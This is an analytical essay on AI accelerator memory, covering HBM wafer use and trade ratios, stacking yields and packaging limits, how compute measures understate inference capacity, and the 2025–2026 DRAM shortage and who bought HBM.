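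Computing power seems to have grown more slowly than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and a summary of that estimate, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the central estimates are right, bandwidth per unit of computing power rose by about 24% a year.

Nvidia's main chips don't clearly show that rise. The H100 has 1.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each dense FP8 PFLOP/s, the H200 has 2.4, and both Blackwell chips have 1.6. Three years of 24% growth would have almost doubled the ratio, but it rose with the H200 and then fell back. Some of the difference between the growth estimates may still be real, because the H200 made up a large share of sales for a while and other designers' chips have their own ratios. But I don't think the gap is good evidence that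 memory grew faster than computing power, because the two intervals overlap slightly and the estimates may not cover the same chips and dates.

Comparisons across different periods are more misleading. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Comparing that 2.5 with the 4.1 for bandwidth would make bandwidth seem to have grown much faster, because the 4.1 measures growth in the accumulated total since 2022 rather than in new additions during a slower period.

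Bandwidth is also a poor predictor of capacity. Dividing an accelerator's memory capacity by its bandwidth gives 24 GB per TB/s for the H100, 30 for the H200, 24 for the B200, 36 for the B300 and 15 for Rubin. If the chips that provide the 70 million TB/s resemble Nvidia's from the H100 to the B300, they contain between 1.7 and 2.5 EB of HBM. That range can serve as an order-of-magnitude check, but it is much wider than Epoch's interval for bandwidth.

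The growth rates of memory capacity and bandwidth can differ even more. A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200 but the same bandwidth, while a Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B300 and the same amount of memory. Epoch's bandwidth series should therefore climb quickly as Rubins ship in volume, whether or not memory makers produce many more gigabytes. Epoch presents the series as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, and bandwidth is a sensible measure of that.

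### What a unit of computing power can do

All this treats H100-equivalents as a fair measure of a stock's usefulness. For inference, the everyday running of a trained model, they often aren't.

The H200 is the clearest case because it has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 in every format, so it counts as one H100-equivalent by any FLOP/s measure. Yet Nvidia reports that it is 1.9 times as fast as the H100 when running Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and 1.6 times as fast when running the larger GPT-3. Bandwidth alone can't explain these speedups, because the H200 has only 1.43 times the H100's bandwidth.

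Memory capacity explains much of the remaining gain. Nvidia ran the Llama test on a single chip of each kind. The model fits on an H100 only if its weights take up no more than 8 bits each, or 70 GB in total. That leaves 10 GB for KV caches on the H100 and 71 GB on the H200. Nvidia ran 8 conversations at a time on the H100 and 32 on the H200. The GPT-3 test used eight chips of each kind, which left more room for KV caches, and the gain was smaller. Nvidia chose both tests to advertise the H200, so other workloads will probably gain less. But replacing a million H200s with a million H100s would keep the number of H100-equivalents the same while removing 64 million GB of memory and, on work like the Llama test, nearly half the output.

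The underlying problem is that the processor has to wait for data from memory. Ege Erdil's 2023 essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters running on 20 H100s. Producing one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading weights, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time. A larger batch keeps them busier. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends estimating the batch size needed with a roofline model, which compares a workload's needs with the hardware's limits.

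For 8-bit weights the calculation is short. Each parameter takes one byte to read and two operations per conversation, so reading and arithmetic take equally long when:

**Conversations per pass = FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)**

That comes to about 295 for the H100, 310 for the B300 and 455 for Rubin. Below that number, extra FLOP/s do not increase speed. The formula also overstates the hardware's performance, because the chip must read a separate KV cache for each conversation in addition to the shared weights.

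Long contexts make those numbers hard to approach. For example, the weights of Dean's hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would occupy 5 TB of the 20.7 TB of memory in a rack of 72 Rubins. If a task with 400,000 tokens of context needs 500 GB of cache, the remaining memory can hold 31 such tasks. Each pass then has to read nearly all the memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond.

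If Nvidia had fitted half as much memory to each Rubin, at the same bandwidth, only 10 tasks would fit instead of 31. Each pass would be about twice as fast because there would be less to read, but the rack would still produce about a third fewer tokens per second. If the bandwidth were halved as well, output would fall by about two thirds in total. The rack would have the same number of H100-equivalents in all three cases.

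But FLOP/s still matter for prefill. Processing 400,000 tokens of input takes at least 8 × 10^18 operations, which would occupy the whole rack for about 3 seconds at its peak dense FP4 rate. Prefill for 31 tasks takes 100 seconds, compared with 150 seconds to write 10,000 tokens for each. Training large models from scratch also relies more on arithmetic, so H100-equivalents are better suited to forecasting training compute than to forecasting how many AI agents the world can run.

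In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Growth in FLOP/s therefore understated the gain in useful capacity over that year. Faster links between chips also contributed to the gain, so memory doesn't explain the whole difference.

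## How much wafer area one accelerator's memory uses

A B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, but making that memory takes only about 2.5 times as much DRAM wafer area, because memory makers now fit 24 gigabits on a die roughly the size of the H100's 16-gigabit die. One wafer supplies the HBM for eight or nine H100s, or for three or four accelerators of either newer type, the B300 or Rubin. These estimates could be off by a third, mainly because memory makers don't publish their yields.

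### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes more wafer

All DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) explains that these cells are much the same in DDR5, LPDDR5X and HBM. The circuits around the cells differ, and those in HBM take up far more of the die.

HBM gets its bandwidth from having many connections. One HBM die has 256 data connections, compared with 16 on an LPDDR die, and each needs its own circuitry. The signals also have to pass through the dies below. More than 1,200 signal wires run through an HBM stack in through-silicon vias (TSVs), the metal-filled holes that link the layers, and the area a via takes up can't hold memory cells. A 12-high stack has 60,000 or more of these holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules*. Vias also carry power, and Patel and colleagues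 report that SK Hynix increased the number of power vias almost sixfold for HBM3E because the upper layers weren't getting a steady enough power supply.

SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while its DDR4, the predecessor of DDR5, stores 0.296 on the 1z process. A 16-gigabit die is therefore about 100 mm² as HBM3 and 54 mm² as DDR4, which makes the HBM3 die 1.85 times as large.

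A larger die is also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 90% of the 54 mm² dies are good, about 82% of the 100 mm² dies will be good. HBM wafers then go through steps that DDR5 wafers skip: machines etch the vias, fill them with metal, grind the wafer down until the vias show on the back, and add solder bumps to both sides. Some dies that would work in an ordinary memory module fail because they can't pass enough power up the stack or they run too hot. Patel and colleagues think HBM makers lose more at this stage than in stacking.

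Stacking losses are expensive because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack, including all its good dies. The share of stacks that survive falls with each added layer, and it falls faster when bonding is less reliable:

| Success per layer | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

Patel and colleagues give 87% for twelve layers at 99% per layer, which looks like an arithmetic error. Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has sent a 16-layer HBM4 to customers for testing, so the 16-high column will matter soon.

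Each stack also needs a base die. Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced base dies on a DRAM process, so an 8-high stack used nine dies' worth of wafer and a 12-high stack used thirteen. Taller stacks spread the base die's area over more memory but lose more to stacking failures. At a 99% stacking yield per layer, the base die and stacking losses together add about 22% to the wafer area per gigabyte for both heights. At 98%, the 12-high stack uses more wafer area per gigabyte than the 8-high stack.

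For a 12-high stack with SK Hynix's HBM3 density, these factors multiply to about 2.5:

- 1.85 for the larger die
- 1.09 for the additional defects in a larger die
- 1.13 for stacking losses at 99% per layer
- 1.08 for the base die

For the total to reach three, another 18% of dies would have to fail because of faults in the vias, the power supply or the speed and heat tests, leaving about 60% of the HBM dies on a wafer in working stacks. TrendForce estimated a yield of 50 to 60% in May 2024, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024). A factor of three is therefore plausible, but nearly half of it comes from yields that outsiders can only estimate.

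### The published ratios

The industry calls this factor the trade ratio. It is the number of gigabytes of DDR5 a manufacturer gives up to make one gigabyte of HBM on the same wafer capacity. We can use it to add different kinds of DRAM together. At a ratio of three, a gigabyte of HBM counts as three DDR5-equivalent gigabytes.

Most of the public figures originate with Micron. An investor's notes on a Micron call in early 2024, *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, record a ratio of 3:1 for HBM3E. Micron repeated that figure in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and added that the ratio "only increases with future generations of HBM". In August 2026, Micron executive Sumit Sadana said the ratio would reach nearly 4:1 by the time the company has moved through HBM4 to HBM4E, the version due in 2027 (TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era*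 (2026)). Micron hasn't given a separate figure for HBM4, the memory in Rubin, but these statements imply a ratio between 3:1 and 4:1.

In its Hot Chips talk the same month, Micron gave the threefold figure specifically for HBM3E, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which was written during the talk. Micron attributed the figure to the combined overhead of chip design, packaging and complex manufacturing, so it includes losses as well as die size. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) applies the same ratio to HBM in general, directly after a passage about HBM4 stacks. A reader could easily conclude that Micron had claimed 3:1 for HBM4, which would contradict what Micron's executives tell investors.

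Micron benefits when people believe the ratio is high and rising, because that implies growth in HBM will keep ordinary DRAM scarce, and Micron sells both. But a high ratio also raises Micron's costs. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that managers named it as one of two causes of higher DRAM cost per bit in the near term, which they would have less reason to mention if they wanted only to impress investors. A better reason for caution is that Micron's figure for HBM3E stayed at exactly three between early 2024 and August 2026. Its yields must have changed in that time, so three is probably a rounded planning figure.

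Other published ratios are equal or higher. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives a figure of three to four times as many wafers per bit for HBM as for DDR5. TechInsights takes chips apart to analyze them and doesn't sell memory, although its customers include memory makers. In an interview summarized in Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*, the stock analyst Stacy Rasgon uses a ratio of four and counts the "extra logic dies" among the reasons. Counting those dies makes sense for total silicon, but a base die made in a logic factory doesn't use DRAM wafers.

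The other commonly quoted figure of four comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which attributed it to unnamed industry experts. According to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), the newspaper counted each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of standard DRAM and each gigabyte of GDDR7 graphics memory as 1.7. It used these multipliers to estimate AI's share of world DRAM, so higher multipliers would increase the estimate. It is hard to give this figure much weight as separate evidence without knowing who the experts are or which HBM generation they had in mind.

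The 1.7 ratio for GDDR7 is easier to check. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) compares the density of chips presented at a circuit design conference. On Samsung's 1b process, LPDDR5X stores 0.447 gigabits per mm² and GDDR7 stores 0.309, so GDDR7 takes 1.45 times the area per bit. Lower yields could explain the difference between 1.45 and 1.7, but 1.7 looks somewhat high. At that ratio, the 128 GB of GDDR7 that Nvidia announced for the Rubin CPX would have used as much wafer area as 218 GB of DDR5, a quarter of what a Rubin's HBM uses at 3:1. Ahmad and colleagues report that the CPX has since almost disappeared from Nvidia's plans for 2026.

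TrendForce's research arm published lower figures for HBM in 2024. In March, TechPowerUp (2024) reported, it estimated that an HBM die was 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and process, with yields 20 to 30% lower. By those figures, HBM uses 1.7 to 2.1 times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. In May it put the additional area at 60% and the HBM yield at 50 to 60%. If DDR5 yields are around 90%, the ratio becomes 2.4 to 2.9. That is an increase of about 40% in two months, which is faster than the manufacturing could have changed. SK Hynix's densities suggest that the difference in die area is more than 60%.

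Some figures that resemble trade ratios compare manufacturing costs rather than wafer use. Mark Webb, a consultant who models memory costs, estimated in 2025 that a bit of HBM cost three times as much to make as a bit of DDR5, and that HBM4 would raise this to four times (Webb, in *HBM Memory Future*). Manufacturing cost includes packaging, testing and the base die, so it can rise without any change in wafer use. Webb also expects costs to fall by 15% a year for two years within each HBM generation, as manufacturers gain experience. The trade ratio is likely to follow a similar pattern, jumping when a new generation arrives and then declining as yields improve.

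People also misapply the ratio to the conventional output lost when wafers move to HBM. Moving 100,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM removes 100,000 wafers' worth of DDR5, and those wafers then yield about a third as many gigabytes. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* correctly notes that HBM takes about three times the silicon per gigabyte, but wrongly concludes that moving 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month removes the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000 wafers of conventional output.

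### How new processes raise bits per wafer

DRAM makers periodically introduce a manufacturing process with smaller cells, which fits more bits on each wafer. The recent generations are 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron calls the last two 1-beta and 1-gamma. Samsung's 1c process produces about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process if the same share of dies works, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). Micron's 1-gamma process is 30% denser than its 1-beta process, according to the company's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

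Gains in DRAM density let a factory produce more memory from the same number of wafers, but these gains have slowed. Density once grew about a hundredfold per decade. Over the last decade it only doubled, because the capacitors are now so narrow and hold so little charge that they are hard to read.

A new process can at first produce fewer good bits per wafer than an older one. Ahmad and colleagues put the yield of Samsung's 1c process at around 50% in 2025. If the older 1a process yielded 90%, a 1c wafer with 70% more bits would have produced about 6% fewer good bits than a 1a wafer.

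HBM benefits less than DDR5 from a new process. Samsung went from 1a for HBM3E to 1c for HBM4, skipping a generation, but the new die still holds 24 gigabits. The designers used the space they saved for up to four times as many vias, which HBM4 needs for its doubled data connections and for twice as many banks, the blocks of memory that can work independently. The trade ratio is rising partly because each new process makes DDR5 denser, while HBM designers use some of the improvement for bandwidth.

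Another reason may be that HBM is being compared with DDR5 made on a newer process. Micron still makes HBM4 on 1-beta, while 1-gamma was due to supply most of its DRAM bits by the second half of 2026. An HBM die that uses three times the area of 1-beta DDR5 uses 3.9 times the area of 1-gamma DDR5. Micron doesn't state which processes its ratio compares. Its HBM4E will move to 1-gamma, so the ratio of nearly four for that generation probably reflects the die's design more than an older process.

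### From a wafer to an accelerator

Estimating the memory output of a wafer starts with the number of dies that fit on it. Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some area at the edge is wasted. A standard approximation is:

**Dies per wafer = wafer area ÷ die area − π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)**

A 300 mm DRAM wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². For the 100 mm² HBM3 die, the formula gives 707 − 67 = 640 dies per wafer. At 2 GB each, they hold 1,280 GB before any losses.

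The die areas for the later accelerators are less certain. For Rubin's HBM4, *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026), a design study, uses dimensions of 10 by 11.8 mm, or 118 mm². As a check, Micron's Hot Chips talk showed a package with more than 12,000 mm² of silicon, including eight 12-high HBM4 stacks, and the speaker put the memory at eight times the area of the processors. Eight ninths of 12,000 mm² is about 10,700 mm², or 103 mm² for each of the 104 memory dies, base dies included. The speaker also described each of the two processors as roughly the largest size a lithography machine can print, which is 858 mm² (Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips ‘26*). Eight times the combined area of two such processors is 132 mm² per memory die. The design study's 118 mm² is in the middle of this range.

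TechInsights took apart a Micron HBM3E stack from the B300 and found twelve 24-gigabit dies made on the 1-beta process (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*). Samsung's GDDR7 became 61% denser between 1z and 1b, and the same improvement on SK Hynix's HBM3 would fit 24 gigabits into 93 mm², which gives a low estimate for the area of each die. The die should be smaller than HBM4's 118 mm², since TrendForce (2024) reports that the die grew between the two generations while its capacity stayed the same. An estimate of 105 mm² is about halfway between these two figures.

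The table uses an assumed yield of 60%, where yield is the share of dies that end up in working stacks. The range for each accelerator combines yields of 50 to 70% with the lowest and highest die areas above, except for the H100, where only the yield varies.

| | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM per accelerator, GB | 80 | 288 | 288 |
| Die area, mm² | 100 | 105 | 118 |
| GB per die | 2 | 3 | 3 |
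| Dies per wafer | 640 | 608 | 538 |
| GB per wafer before losses | 1,280 | 1,824 | 1,614 |
| Good GB per wafer at 60% | 768 | 1,094 | 968 |
| Good GB after allowing for base dies | 683 | 1,010 | 968 |
| Wafers per accelerator | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Range | 0.10–0.14 | 0.22–0.39 | 0.22–0.40 |

Rubin has no deduction for base dies because SK Hynix and Samsung now use ones made on logic processes. TSMC makes SK Hynix's, and Samsung's own foundry makes Samsung's. Micron still makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, which would raise the figure for a Rubin with Micron stacks to about 0.32 if those dies come from the same production lines. All three companies have begun supplying HBM4 for Vera Rubin, according to TrendForce.

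The B300's memory uses about 2.4 times as much wafer area as the H100's but holds 3.6 times as many gigabytes, because the output per wafer grew by almost half. Rubin's memory uses almost the same wafer area as the B300's, because the larger HBM4 die offsets the area saved on base dies.

A fixed trade ratio hides this improvement. At 3:1, an H100's memory is 240 DDR5-equivalent gigabytes and a B300's is 864, still 3.6 times as much. But the silicon area of a DDR5-equivalent gigabyte shrinks whenever ordinary DRAM becomes denser, so these totals are useful for comparing products made at the same time but misleading across several years.

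The estimates can also be used to test the published trade ratios. Samsung's 1b LPDDR5X is a reasonable stand-in for DDR5 of the same generation. At its density, a 16-gigabit die is 36 mm², and a wafer with a 90% yield produces about 3,350 gigabytes of working memory. Dividing that by the HBM output in the table gives a trade ratio of 3.3 for the B300's HBM3E and 3.5 for Rubin's HBM4. Both are a little above Micron's figure for HBM3E and within TechInsights' range of three to four.

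This only partly supports Micron. Die area alone gives a ratio of about 2.0 for the B300 and 2.2 for Rubin, and the rest depends mostly on the assumed yields. If 70% of HBM dies ended up in working stacks, Rubin's ratio would be 3.0 instead of 3.5, and at 50% it would be 4.2. Each of the published ratios could be correct for some manufacturer at some time.

Yields differ between manufacturers. Samsung's yield on 1c was 50% in 2025. Combined with a stacking yield of 89%, that would leave 44% of dies in working stacks, and a Rubin with only that memory would need about 0.40 wafers. Micron told investors in mid-2026 that its HBM4 yields were improving faster than it had expected (S&P Global (2026)). Yields usually improve over a memory product's lifetime, so Rubins made in 2027 will probably need less wafer area than the first ones.

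### Stacking and packaging capacity

A manufacturer needs more than wafers to produce HBM. The wafers first go through a DRAM factory, on machines that could otherwise make DDR5. They then need equipment for making vias, which ordinary DRAM doesn't use, before bonding machines stack the dies. Finally, a packaging firm such as TSMC mounts the finished stacks beside a processor, a step TSMC calls CoWoS. Webb explains in *Five Fun HBM Facts* that the memory maker or its contractor stacks and tests the HBM before delivery, so CoWoS doesn't include the stacking, although reports sometimes treat it as if it did.

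Patel and colleagues identify via-making equipment as the main bottleneck in converting a DRAM production line to HBM. The industry therefore often quotes HBM capacity as "TSV capacity", meaning the number of wafers a month that can receive vias. TSV capacity can't be added to DRAM wafer capacity, because the wafers that receive vias are already counted as DRAM wafers. A company that can make 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and add vias to 30,000 of them has a total capacity of 100,000 wafers, not 130,000.

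Problems at the bonding stage can stop production even when there are plenty of wafers. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from one firm, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered some from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its maintenance staff in April 2025. Patel and colleagues judged that, without those staff, SK Hynix would within months, or possibly weeks, have become unable to ship its main products. Hanmi sent the staff back when SK Hynix placed a small new order.

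These limits affect the rest of the memory market differently. If HBM makers run short of bonding machines, accelerators are delayed, but the DRAM wafers can still become DDR5. If they have enough bonding machines but too few wafers, every additional HBM stack leaves less memory for phones, PCs and servers. New bonding machines would then increase the supply of HBM and reduce the supply of other memory. Poor yields worsen both shortages, because a stack that fails at the last layer has already used wafer area and bonding-machine time.

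Micron is expanding both wafer and packaging capacity. It expects its HBM packaging plant in Singapore to contribute meaningfully in 2027 and its new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in the middle of that year. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, and that its production takes 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5's. At that pace, the HBM in an accelerator finished in December comes from wafers started before July.

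### DRAM outside the package

The wafer estimates so far cover only HBM. With the full 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X per Vera CPU, each Rubin has another 750 GB outside its package. The 1.5 TB equals eight of the 192 GB modules Micron offers for this kind of system. James reports in *Micron enters high volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* that the platform supports up to 2 TB per CPU with larger modules, or 1,000 GB per Rubin.

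LPDDR5X uses the same cells as DDR5 and has no through-silicon vias or wide interface, so one gigabyte can count as roughly one DDR5-equivalent gigabyte. If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the 288 GB of HBM in a Rubin counts as 864 DDR5-equivalent gigabytes. The original 750 GB of LPDDR5X per Rubin adds almost as much again to the wafer requirement. Nvidia later halved the LPDDR5X to 375 GB per Rubin in response to the memory shortage.

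For comparison, the Grace CPU in the previous generation of racks has 512 GB of LPDDR5X, of which 480 GB is usable. Patel, Koch and Tanj think the other 32 GB is reserved for correcting errors. Each Grace serves two B300s, so there is 256 GB of installed LPDDR5X per accelerator. The last column of the table below uses the previous table's wafer estimates for HBM and 3,350 GB per wafer for LPDDR5X.

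| | LPDDR5X per accelerator, GB | HBM, DDR5-equivalent GB at 3:1 | Total, DDR5-equivalent GB | Total wafers per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 with Grace | 256 | 864 | 1,120 | 0.36 |
| Rubin, full LPDDR5X | 750 | 864 | 1,614 | 0.52 |
| Rubin, halved LPDDR5X | 375 | 864 | 1,239 | 0.41 |

HBM4 probably uses more than three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5. At a ratio of 3.5:1, Rubin's memory totals 1,758 DDR5-equivalent gigabytes with the full LPDDR5X and 1,383 with half of it. At 4:1, the totals are 1,902 and 1,527.

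Based on HBM alone, Rubin would appear to need about as much wafer production for memory as the B300. With its full LPDDR5X, Rubin's total is 44% higher than the B300's at a 3:1 ratio, and with half the LPDDR5X it is 11% higher.

Webb says that most of the memory bits in advanced AI systems are outside the HBM. This is true of Rubin, which has 72% of its gigabytes in LPDDR5X at the full amount and 57% at half, but not of the B300 with Grace, where the share is 47%. Webb refers to DDR5 and may be counting more of the system than these modules, since data centers also contain storage servers and ordinary CPU servers with their own DRAM. Those servers aren't attached to particular accelerators, so any figure per accelerator would depend on how the operator builds the rest of the data center.

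Nvidia freed as much wafer capacity by halving the LPDDR5X as it would have by removing 94 GB of HBM from each Rubin at a trade ratio of four, or 125 GB at a ratio of three. Either amount is a third or more of the processor's HBM.

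## How the memory shortage of 2025–2026 developed

The shortage that led Nvidia to halve Rubin's LPDDR5X developed quickly. As late as September 10, 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) projected that DRAM prices would fall in the first half of 2026, but prices for large buyers nearly tripled between September 2025 and March 2026. By August 2026, the three big makers had reportedly sold all their DRAM and HBM output for 2027. AI data centers caused most of the shortage, though much of what they bought was ordinary server memory rather than HBM.

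### From falling prices to sold-out factories

Large buyers usually renegotiate DRAM contract prices every quarter, but HBM contracts run for a year. Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers, and the first HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below 2025 prices, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025).

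The balance changed in the third quarter. Cloud companies were installing more AI servers than expected, and they began to stockpile DDR5 and plan purchases through 2027. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) recounts that many electronics companies had let their stocks run down over the summer because they weren't sure what US tariffs would cost them. In September, Micron raised its prices by 30%.

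Memory prices rose faster than forecasters expected. In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce first forecast an increase of 55–60%, then raised it on February 2 to 90–95%, with PC memory prices at least doubling. If the February forecast was right, memory that cost $100 in September cost about $280 by March. Spot prices, which buyers pay for small immediate purchases, rose even faster. Burch puts the increase for DDR5 at 600% in six months.

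On October 30, 2025, Samsung said that its HBM for 2026 was virtually sold out and that demand would exceed supply even after its planned expansion (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Electronics*). In December, Micron announced that it would wind down Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers.

Price increases slowed in mid-2026, to a forecast 13–18% for the third quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to PC and phone makers nearing the limit of what they could afford. Several American cloud companies had also signed multi-year agreements that restricted further increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

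Samsung told investors in July that it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into such agreements. It expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). A few days later, industry sources told DIGITIMES that all three makers had sold out of DRAM and HBM for 2027 (*2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠*, 2026). That may be slightly too strong, since the English account describes only "much of" the negotiations as complete (Han, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, 2026). In October, the brokerage KB Securities estimated that customers had booked all of Samsung's HBM for 2027 and 80% of its total memory output for that year (EconoTimes, *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output*, 2026).

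On November 18, TrendForce presented new forecasts in Seoul. It expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, the 2027 forecasts amount to an increase of 8–31% over the year.

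Consumers noticed the shortage early, as the price of a 32 GB DDR5 kit for PCs more than doubled between July and December 2025, according to Burch. CSIS reports that American trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical device manufacturers and retailers asked the Trump administration in June 2026 to act on memory shortages. TrendForce expects smartphone shipments to fall by 7.8% and laptop shipments by 10.6% in 2027, while server shipments rise by 21% (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Phone and laptop makers pass the cost of memory on to customers, who then keep their old devices for longer.

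### Who bought the HBM

The best public account of HBM demand before and during the first months of the shortage is Epoch AI's component study, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

**HBM demand in dollars = accelerators × GB per accelerator × price per GB ÷ packaging yield**

Epoch divides the amount of HBM in working chips by the packaging yield, because the HBM in a failed package is lost. At TrendForce's average price for 2026, $1.67 per gigabit or about $13.40 per GB, a million B300s would need $3.8 billion of HBM. If 95% of packages work, the designer would have to buy about $4.1 billion of it.

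Epoch counts accelerators by adding quarterly sales to the chips that designers made but did not sell. The unsold chips include 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s, left over after the US restricted their export in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s. Epoch places the demand for HBM about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, because the memory is added during packaging.

Epoch estimates supply separately by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. It then checks each year's total against public data, mainly Micron's figures for the whole market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The yearly totals are more reliable than the quarterly ones because makers don't report HBM revenue consistently.

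The four designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024, 90% in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market roughly doubled. In TrendForce's own estimates for 2025, the four designers' share is 95% and Nvidia's is 68%, compared with 90% and 69% in Epoch's, so the main result doesn't depend on Epoch's method.

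The table shows what the four designers spent on chip components.

| Component | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 2.6× |
| Processor dies | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.3× |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 2.1× |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 1.9× |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 2.4× |

HBM rose from 52% of component cost in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts these shares at 48–56% and 60–67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, so in that case the increase is clear. If every component's cost is at an unfavorable extreme at once, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap.

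The four designers' purchases could have risen because each accelerator used more memory, because there were more accelerators, or because export controls removed competing buyers. Epoch mentions all three factors but doesn't calculate how much each contributed, though its figures allow a rough estimate.

The effect of export controls is the easiest to bound. Everyone outside the four designers spent about $5.9 billion on HBM in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025, a fall of $2.4 billion. The 2024 figure includes a rush by Chinese companies to stockpile HBM before American controls took effect at the end of December. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month, worth $1.3–1.7 billion. Without that rush, the fall would have been about $1 billion. But without the controls, Chinese purchases would probably have grown. If the other buyers had kept their 2024 share of the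 market, they would have bought $8 billion more in 2025 than they did. The controls therefore freed between $1 billion and $8 billion of HBM for the four designers, whose purchases grew by $19.4 billion. Most of that growth came from makers selling more HBM, or selling it at higher prices.

Comparing HBM with other components helps separate growth in memory per accelerator from growth in the number of accelerators. Epoch's shares and wafer totals imply that Nvidia used about 135,000 advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 283,000 in 2025, or 2.1 times as many. Its use of packaging wafers also doubled, from 187,000 to 377,000. Nvidia's spending on HBM grew by a factor of 2.9, so it spent about 1.4 times as much on HBM per logic wafer, though some of that increase may reflect higher prices rather than more gigabytes.

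The result looks different per accelerator because each Blackwell package has two large processor dies where a Hopper has one. If between half and two thirds of the accelerators Nvidia made in 2025 were Blackwells, with dies about as large as Hopper's, the number of packages rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, while spending on HBM per package rose by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3. Measured by package, the growth in Nvidia's HBM demand therefore came mostly from larger memories, but measured by processor silicon, which is closer to computing power, it came mostly from making more silicon with a similar amount of memory per unit.

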